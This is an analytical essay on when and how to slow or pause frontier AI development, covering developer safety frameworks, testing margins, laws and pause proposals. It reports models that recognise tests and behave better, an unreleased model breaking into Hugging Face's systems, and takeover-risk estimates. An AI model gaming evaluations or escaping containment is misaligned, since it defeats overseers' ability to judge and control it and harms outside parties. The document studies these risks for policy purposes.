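The nearest substitute is better defence. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the idea from catastrophes to more diffuse risks. Their example is computer security. When worms began to spread through the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Similar defences against biological attack include screening synthetic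 biology orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

Unlike immunity, these defences do not build up by themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They blame governments for investing too little. Restricting a dangerous ability for a few months therefore helps much more if defenders use the time, and may do almost nothing otherwise.

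Unlike a virus, a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better, which favours earlier action. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 5%. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise it and hold back, the test catches only 40%, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 13%. An overseer with an η of 10% should relax in the first case and act in the second.

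After the first wave of Covid-19, governments could lock down again and do it better. An AI catastrophe that killed most people, or left people permanently unable to control AI systems, would allow no second attempt. This is the strongest reason to act earlier, because it makes missing a real threat so much worse than a false alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of such a loss, and that forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

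That is a good reason to start with defences, which both sides want, but it does not settle the decisions on which they conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of these conflicts have no compromise. Publishing powerful models, for example, spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could release something uncontrollable if it isn't. They recommend cautiously promoting open models for now while preparing to change course. Because a government that changes course cannot recall models already published, even this cautious policy depends on a judgment that the danger is improbable for now.

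### Whether a slow start would help

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020), written in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, argued that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the world over years instead of days, which should let people learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all of these opportunities and that most institutions had missed them. Governments had the experience of SARS, but did not apply it well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus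 as no worse than flu.

In a later addendum, she found the record mixed. The British government delayed locking down against the Alpha variant because it did not want to cancel Christmas, and Britain and Canada banned travel over Omicron when it was already spreading within both countries. But governments generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least against threats like ones they have already faced.

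Some readers thought the analogy too gloomy. One replied that people can prevent the deployment of a dangerous AI system, whereas nobody can prevent new viruses from arising. That is true, but prevention requires acting before anything has gone wrong, which most governments failed to do in early 2020. The same reader argued that the two months institutions took to respond, from mid-January to mid-March, were too slow for the virus but should be fast enough for AI. The doubling times support this. In two months, infections that double every three days go through about 20 doublings, while AI abilities that double every 3.6 months go through little more than half of one.

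But the reader added that AI may never produce an obvious crisis like the one that made governments hurry in 2020. Without one, governments would probably act at the speed of ordinary legislation. A law that took two years would come into force after six to seven doublings, when the ability that prompted it had grown about a hundredfold.

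## The thresholds developers and regulators now use

Developers can adopt thresholds without waiting for a legislature, and they wrote most of the ones now in use. Anthropic published the first set in September 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous abilities and describes how the company will test for them and respond. The current frameworks from three leading developers are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

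| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, evading oversight, automated AI research |
| When it assesses them | Every 3 to 6 months, and when it releases a significantly more capable model | During development and before release | Before a new frontier model's first release, and after a material gain in ability |
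| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| If safeguards are not ready | Promises delay only under certain conditions about rivals | No release at the "High" level, no further development at "Critical" | No release until the remaining risk is acceptable, but development can continue if security is adequate |

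Developers tie safeguards to capability levels, as their rules on biological weapons show. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then secure the model against theft and add protections against misuse before releasing it. If a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI rates it Critical and must halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards. Anthropic's equivalent of High requires filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who can bypass them, and monitoring for misuse.

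Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, but it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. A company can therefore take one of its most expensive precautions outside its own framework. This is good for safety but makes the framework a poor guide to what the company will do.

### Automated AI research, from test to action

All three developers have a threshold for AI that does AI research, the ability most likely to shorten doubling times. Anthropic will treat its threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also treat the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and further acceleration looks likely.

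Anthropic judges the speed by comparing current progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI began to help. Doubling means one year brings two years' worth of progress. In Anthropic's example, effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods) normally grows 9-fold each year, and at double speed it would grow 81-fold.

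Anthropic's experts put their findings into a Risk Report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do. If their case for continuing depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and a separate trust must also approve. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. But it has no deadline for making that determination after the model gains the ability that creates those risks.

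Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for sabotage, and complete ambitious research projects on security. An outside reviewer must examine the Risk Report if the public version leaves out important information, but none of these measures automatically stops research.

In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI did much of the research but a bottleneck elsewhere kept overall progress steady. It reasoned that such a trend might simply continue. That is plausible, but progress could accelerate sharply if the bottleneck disappeared, and a threshold based on overall speed would give no warning. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define and that earlier, more measurable ones might be sensible.

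OpenAI uses one indicator meant to give early warning and another that it calls "lagging". The early indicator is an AI research scientist better than any human. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have gone through about three generations before the lagging indicator was met. The real warning has to come from OpenAI's High level, which is equivalent to giving every researcher a capable engineering assistant.

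### How large a safety margin must be

A safety margin is the gap between the level that triggers a response and the level that is dangerous. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels so that a model triggers an alert before it can reach a critical level between assessments. If progress makes the gap too small, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. Its framework doesn't specify the size of the gap.

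The necessary size follows from the growth rate. In the worst case, a system reaches the alert level the day after a test. The overseer then has to wait for the next test, get the results and install the safeguards, while the ability keeps growing. To be ready in time, it needs a margin of

2^((testing interval + time to get results + time to install safeguards) / doubling time)

Suppose results take one month and safeguards take three.

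| Testing interval | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | × 1.5 | × 2.6 | × 6.9 |
| 3 months | × 1.8 | × 3.8 | × 15 |
| 6 months | × 2.4 | × 6.9 | × 47 |

At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, an overseer who tests twice a year and fears a time horizon of 40 hours needs to set an alert at just under 6 hours. That assumes the tests reveal everything the system can do. If they reveal only half of it, the alert should be set at just under 3 hours.

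Anthropic's first policy called for a test whenever effective compute had grown fourfold and for a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months. The rest of the buffer, a factor of 1.5, leaves 2.2 months to respond, which is tight but not unreasonable. Unlike a fixed six-month interval, an interval tied to compute also shortens when compute grows faster. At 81-fold growth a year, the next test would come after 3.8 months.

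Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure. But uncertainty about the right buffer is a reason to choose a generous one, and without a published figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the margin is large enough. Anthropic also extended its testing interval for improvements made after a model's main training from three months to six, because frequent testing left staff too little time to improve the tests. By the lag formula, the extra three months are worthwhile if better tests reveal 80% of a model's ability instead of 45%.

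### Staged alerts in Austin

Austin, Texas, had a more exact system for Covid-19. From May 2020 the city moved between five stages of restrictions according to the seven-day average of new hospital admissions. To choose the triggers, Yang and colleagues simulated epidemics under different sets of them and looked for the set that required the least time in strict stages while keeping intensive care within capacity with high probability (*Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity with minimal closures*, 2021).

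They based the triggers on hospital admissions because these rise before intensive-care wards fill, and hospitals can count them more completely than a testing programme can count infections. The other policies they simulated, including France's triggers based on intensive care, either restricted people more than necessary or tightened too late to prevent a severe surge.

These results assume that the public complies and that the city can impose the restrictions. In the winter of 2020, the city's chart set the threshold for the strictest stage at an average of 50 admissions a day, and officials declared that stage on 23 December. When they tried to stop restaurants serving indoors late at night over the New Year holiday, the state objected and the Texas Supreme Court blocked the order, so the city lacked the legal power to carry out part of its response.

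Austin's designers knew roughly how many intensive-care beds the city had, whereas nobody knows exactly how capable an AI model must be to become too dangerous. AI developers can therefore be excused for some vagueness about where the danger begins, but they do know how often they test and how long their safeguards take to install.

### What OpenAI did when a threshold came close

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

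OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models themselves.

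OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. The company released Astra two days later (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). The whole process took 27 days. If hacking abilities double every 4.7 months, they grow by about 14% in that time, so the response was fast relative to capability growth, which is the relevant comparison for a capability threshold.

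OpenAI also acted on weak evidence, without waiting until Astra had probably crossed the threshold, which suggests it considered a miss much worse than a false alarm. One of its new monitoring rules comes close to stating an action threshold. When the system raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay is therefore in noticing and deciding. An hour is negligible compared with the doubling time of AI abilities, but it could be a long time if a model is already attacking another company.

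The episode is weaker evidence that OpenAI's framework works as written. The framework called for halting development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards for the Critical level. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified them. OpenAI therefore drew up its requirements after the warning, let work that met them continue, and judged for itself when they were good enough for release. The Hugging Face break-in also makes it impossible to tell how much the threshold alone would have slowed OpenAI.

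OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes a stricter sequence in which developers would have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Preparing that evidence in advance would reduce the margin a trigger needs, because less work would remain once the trigger fired.

### Whether developers will honour an expensive threshold

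A company gives up little by promising to pause until it has to keep the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to follow that rule regardless of what other developers did.

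Anthropic says the overall danger depends on every developer. If it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It says this situation has not yet arisen. It still promises to delay, if necessary, when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It promises the same when every competitor with or close to such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

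The action threshold depends on how close rivals are, which supports making a promise to pause conditional on their progress. Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm and pausing would do 10. If the developer is far ahead, pausing might prevent 80 units of harm, so the developer should pause when the chance of danger is above 12.5% (10/80). If a rival is about to release a similar model, pausing might prevent only 5 units, so it would not be worthwhile even if the danger were certain.

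But Anthropic decides whether those conditions apply, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Clear evidence that no competitor is close will also be rare while several companies are a few months apart. The calculation also leaves out the chance that one developer's pause would persuade rivals or governments to act, in which case the pause could prevent far more than 5 units.

The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. Both can be right if Anthropic was never going to pause alone, because the new policy would then be more accurate and people who trusted the old one would have misjudged the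 company.

Other developers besides Anthropic have retreated. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

Companies can change their safeguards as well as their promises. In May 2025, Anthropic revised its next security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, eight days before first putting that standard into effect. It reasoned that the threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, not from employees stealing one. The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic published it, but a requirement that a company can revise just before having to meet it does not constrain the company much.

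The restrictions on Mythos Preview and the pause at OpenAI show that developers will accept real losses for safety. But those measures lasted weeks, and the companies expected to release their models afterwards. The measures are therefore weak evidence that developers would pause for a year while competitors caught up.

### What the law requires

A law can make a threshold harder to abandon and impose it on every competitor at once. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. It must also test and secure the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

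A training-compute threshold has almost no measurement lag because developers can estimate compute in advance. But compute is an input, so the threshold can miss a dangerous model that needed less of it and catch a harmless one that needed more. The obligations it triggers are moderate enough that some false alarms are tolerable.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not set a level of ability at which the Commission must use these powers.

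California's SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could encourage companies to follow their frameworks, but also to make the commitments in them vaguer.

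New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban.

| Provision | What sets it off | What must or can follow |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic risk | 10^25 operations in training | Action: the developer tests the model and reduces its risks |
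| Commission's enforcement powers | The Commission's judgment | Action: restriction, withdrawal or fines |
| California's framework rule | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Disclosure, plus any action the company has promised |
| California's incident rule | A critical safety incident | Disclosure within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's incident rule | A safety incident | Disclosure within 72 hours |

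The US government has also used its powers to stop a model without publishing a threshold first. The Future of Life Institute reports that within days of Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security. The department acted quickly, but developers cannot prepare for an intervention if they do not know what would trigger it.

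That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more predictable system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He describes SB 53 and the RAISE Act as transparency laws, suited to a time when the risks were less clear. He now wants qualified third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only for those dangers and with protections against political favouritism.

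Amodei's proposal follows aviation, where a regulator must approve an aircraft before it carries passengers. Testing before release would let the government act before the public was exposed. It would also address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, since the same rule would bind its competitors. But testing before release would come too late to prevent some of the danger from automated research, because a company can use a model to build its successor without ever releasing it. Amodei also doesn't say what level of risk would be unacceptable, which is the hardest part of setting the threshold.

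### Error costs, lag and speed

Developers have hardly begun to state how they weigh the two errors. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm it will accept.

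Without a risk tolerance, nobody can work out the action threshold η. OpenAI provides part of what is needed by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This indicates how bad a failure to intervene in time could be, but OpenAI doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept or how much would be lost through an unnecessary delay. Google DeepMind writes of balancing safety with innovation but gives no figures for either.

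Companies could not solve this by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework combining the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51% overall but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk. The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and they predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

A later assessment found similar weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The institute found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide. It recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to overrule their safety advisers, and said it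 was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

Measurement lag depends on what the overseer is watching. Testing before each release catches most dangers to the public in time, if the tests are good. It works less well for models that a company already uses internally. Anthropic's Risk Reports can describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication, and scheduled reports can be six months apart. The latest one can therefore be seven months out of date just before the next appears, long enough for time horizons to grow nearly fourfold. The extra analyses for significantly riskier models shorten that lag, but only after Anthropic has recognised the increase in risk.

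The companies do best on speed of response, at least when they have already prepared the safeguard. OpenAI needed 27 days for Astra and can stop a workload in under a minute. Google DeepMind may choose the specific safeguards only when a model reaches the relevant level, so the margin must also cover the time needed to design them.

A developer could publish a margin without making the judgments about unprecedented catastrophes that setting a risk tolerance requires. It could state the doubling time it assumes, how often it tests, and how long each safeguard takes to install. Outsiders could then check whether its alerts would come early enough, even if they disagreed about how bad the danger was.

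## Speed limits, risk ceilings and planned pauses

When growth is slower, a smaller safety margin is enough. In the earlier example, halving the pace of progress would reduce the margin from 3.8 to about 2 for an overseer who tests every three months. A speed limit can also take effect before anyone knows exactly where the dangerous level is.

### A cap that rises as the regulator learns

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) start from two ways of learning about a new technology. A firm can scale it up and see what happens, which is learning by doing, or wait for time to reveal more about what is already in use, without further scaling. Scaling up is risky because the firm cannot undo it, and waiting delays the benefits. Some side effects appear only after a technology has been in use both widely and for long enough.

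In their model, the technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at the start. A larger scale increases the benefit to society if the technology is good and the harm if it is bad. At each date a firm can raise the scale or hold it steady, but cannot lower it. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to expand, because it captures too much of the gain or bears too little of the harm.

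An adaptive speed limit sets a maximum scale for each date, and the firm may choose any scale up to that maximum. The regulator sets the maximum at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. That choice includes the option value of staying small while more evidence comes in. The regulator can raise the limit as it learns, but never lowers it.

Their first theorem is that no scheme of taxes and bans gives society a better worst case, whatever the firm may privately know and however strongly it favours expansion. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator can do no better than act on its own information. The harder part of the proof shows that the firm's extra knowledge never makes things worse.

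Suppose expansion would bring society 10 units of benefit if the technology is safe and 30 units of harm if it isn't. Society should expand only if the chance of danger is below 25%, but a firm that bears a third of the harm would expand at any chance below 50%. If the firm holds back when the limit would let it expand, it must have learned something that puts the chance above 50%, so its restraint benefits society. If the firm privately puts the chance at 35%, it will expand even though that is worse for society, but a regulator who thought the chance was 20% would also choose expansion. The regulator therefore only has to limit how fast the firm expands.

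The second theorem applies when the technology can take only a finite number of scales. The adaptive speed limit is then the only scheme that gives this guarantee and that the regulator would never want to replace partway through. This matters because a firm that expects a regulator to give way can act to make that happen. Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause shows how easily a promise can be abandoned once keeping it looks unattractive.

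The assumption that scaling is irreversible fits an AI model with public weights better than one that a company can withdraw. The assumption that a technology is either purely good or purely bad is harder to accept for AI. Capability thresholds exist because people expect AI to be useful up to some level and dangerous beyond it, and this assumption rules that out. The theoretical model also has only one firm, and a regulator who can observe the firm's scale and enforce a hard cap.

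The theorems give the form of the rule but not the level of the cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because people learned a great deal from later scaling without significant harm. They also show that their results still hold if safeguards can turn a bad technology into a good one over time. In that case, the value of waiting depends on how quickly the safeguards improve.

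### A ceiling on danger and a deadline for delay

Nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this. A risk ceiling limits the hazard, which in Gan's model is the chance per month of permanently losing human control over AI, given that this has not already happened. A development deadline limits how many months late any level of AI ability may arrive, so that a rival does not get ahead.

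The hazard in the model is

[h + k × (pace of progress)] × e^(−S)

where h is the monthly danger of operating the current model, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2 to S halves the hazard.

Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that a forecasting group published in August 2026. The group supposed that AI would take 18 months at full speed to get from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It put the chance of an AI takeover in that period at 75%, and estimated that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. The regulator's task then works out as follows:

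1. With no safety knowledge, operating the final model carries a hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At this rate a catastrophe would come after 11 days on average.)
2. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The unprotected hazard is about 57 times as high.
3. Since 57 is about 2^5.8, safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times.
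4. If a developer puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. The whole task takes at least 17.2 months.
5. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the original 18 and a delay of 12.

The task fits in the 30 months available only if safety research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes. Below that, no policy can meet both commitments. This minimum depends heavily on the developer's lead. If a rival could catch up in four months, the developer would have only 22 months, and the minimum would rise to 78%.

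### Learning first, then replaying

The 57% figure is generous, because a developer that puts everything into safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that allows for both safety research and the final model, and calls it learn-then-replay. For 12 months the developer builds nothing stronger and puts all its computing power into safety research. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the developer has four times as much, and capability research that used to need half of it now needs an eighth. The developer then follows the original 18-month path a year late and spends the other seven-eighths of its computing power on safety.

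Under this policy, both promises hold if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. Most of the difference from 57% arises because the danger of moving to stronger models doubles the final hazard, which then requires one more halving.

With learn-then-replay, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 8% is calculated at the minimum research productivity the policy can tolerate (69%). If research were less productive than that, the developer would break the ceiling and the risk would be higher. The 75% is calculated at the assumed productivity, at which the risk with learn-then-replay would be 2%.

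These results depend on untested judgments. The AI Futures Project offered its numbers as an example. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk doesn't change the productivity requirement if the ceiling falls in proportion, but it reduces the benefit of delay.

The assumed productivity of safety research is even less certain. The AI Futures Project guessed that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce the same fall. The 17.2 months therefore depend on a guess about how productive safety research is, which a regulator needs to know. If half of what researchers learn from early models stops being useful for the strongest ones,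 learn-then-replay needs safety research to be more productive than assumed.

Under the policy, customers would also receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of their value over five years. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed level, a version with 7.5 months of learning would reduce that loss to 4.1% but still leave an 8% risk. Evidence about how well safety research works is therefore valuable to companies as well as regulators.

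A monthly ceiling also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30), or about 77%. Learn-then-replay is much safer because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end.

### When slowing down makes things worse

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. Under that assumption, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's scenario. Requiring developers to do their research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

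Rules that fix how developers use their computing power make the length of the delay predictable but leave the risk uncertain, whereas a risk ceiling makes the risk predictable but leaves the delay uncertain. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, keeping to the ceiling delays development by 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, by 52 months. A rival would have caught up long before either delay ended. A regulator who adopts a ceiling should therefore decide in advance whether to give up the ceiling or the lead if safety research is less productive than expected.

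### What delay costs people now alive

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that discussions of AI risk often leave out the harm done by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure the diseases that kill them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps them as healthy as 20-year-olds, and they live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, and the only choice is now or never, launching gives people longer lives on average when

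(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

When the launch can wait for safety research, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay if this is negative. Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch, at 1/40, and m₁ after a successful one, at 1/1,400. The formula gives these delays:

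| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

If research makes little progress, waiting isn't worth the deaths in the meantime, and if progress is very fast, only a short wait is needed. Under the formula, the best time to launch can also come while the risk is still high. When the risk falls by 10% a year, that time is when the chance of killing everyone is down to about 19%.

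Bostrom then allows the speed of safety research to vary. He expects it to be fastest just after a system powerful enough to launch exists, because researchers can study that system instead of its weaker predecessors. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the developer should launch sooner when it passes and later when it fails.

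Gan found the case for a late pause weaker than Bostrom suggests. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause helped most at the very start, when it cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting later helped noticeably only if stronger models tripled the productivity of safety research and half of the earlier knowledge was lost. Even then, waiting about nine months only lowered the risk from 30% to 27%. A late pause also cannot undo a catastrophe that happens before it begins. But Gan does not distinguish between a system in a laboratory and one in wide use, and Bostrom's pause would come between those two stages. That pause works only if developers can contain an undeployed system, which OpenAI failed to do when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face.

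Bostrom's formula also overstates the deaths during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life. But most people now alive will die decades from now, and the current 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. With a rate of 1%, which allows for some ageing, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is more than eight years instead of eight months. These figures make the case against delay much weaker, though still not negligible.

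The most important limit of Bostrom's models is his choice to count only people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent every future generation, and his earlier work showed that very long delays could be justified if those generations count. He leaves that analysis for later and says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Proposals from 2026

Several groups proposed ways to slow AI development in the summer of 2026, mostly because they expected AI to take over AI research. In June the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published *When AI Builds Itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Fortune (2026) reports some of their evidence, including that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, though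 more code does not necessarily mean proportionally faster research. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement* (2026) reprints the central argument, that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development so that society and safety research could keep up. The Institute promised to help build the systems that a credible pause would need.

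Having the option to pause is different from pausing, and EM360Tech notes that Anthropic did not claim that self-improving AI had arrived. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes the underlying fear that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI.

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 initial signatures. Willison later counted 1,324, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not start one. They did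 not specify what should trigger a slowdown, which probably made it easier for people with different views to sign.

The AI Futures Project answered a week later with four options for the US government:

- a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research;
- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier;
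- a limit on the risk each company may take, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The group would begin with the pause because it needs almost no preparation, then move to either the second or third option, and finally to the risk limit. To stop companies from labelling capability research as safety research, the group would make them publish nearly everything they produced with the safety share. Competitors would then benefit from any disguised capability work as much as the company that paid for it.

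The group prefers the risk limit because fixed shares of computing power add most of their delay early, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research. But the limit depends on assessors who can quantify an unprecedented risk while companies press them for a lower estimate. The group admits that 1% a month is enormously high. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

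The Institute for Progress, a policy research group, proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to either spreading the benefits of existing AI or making further automation safer. The Institute does not think current evidence justifies doing this yet, but it wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to draft the guidelines in advance. It also favours preparations that would be useful even if the feared acceleration never came.

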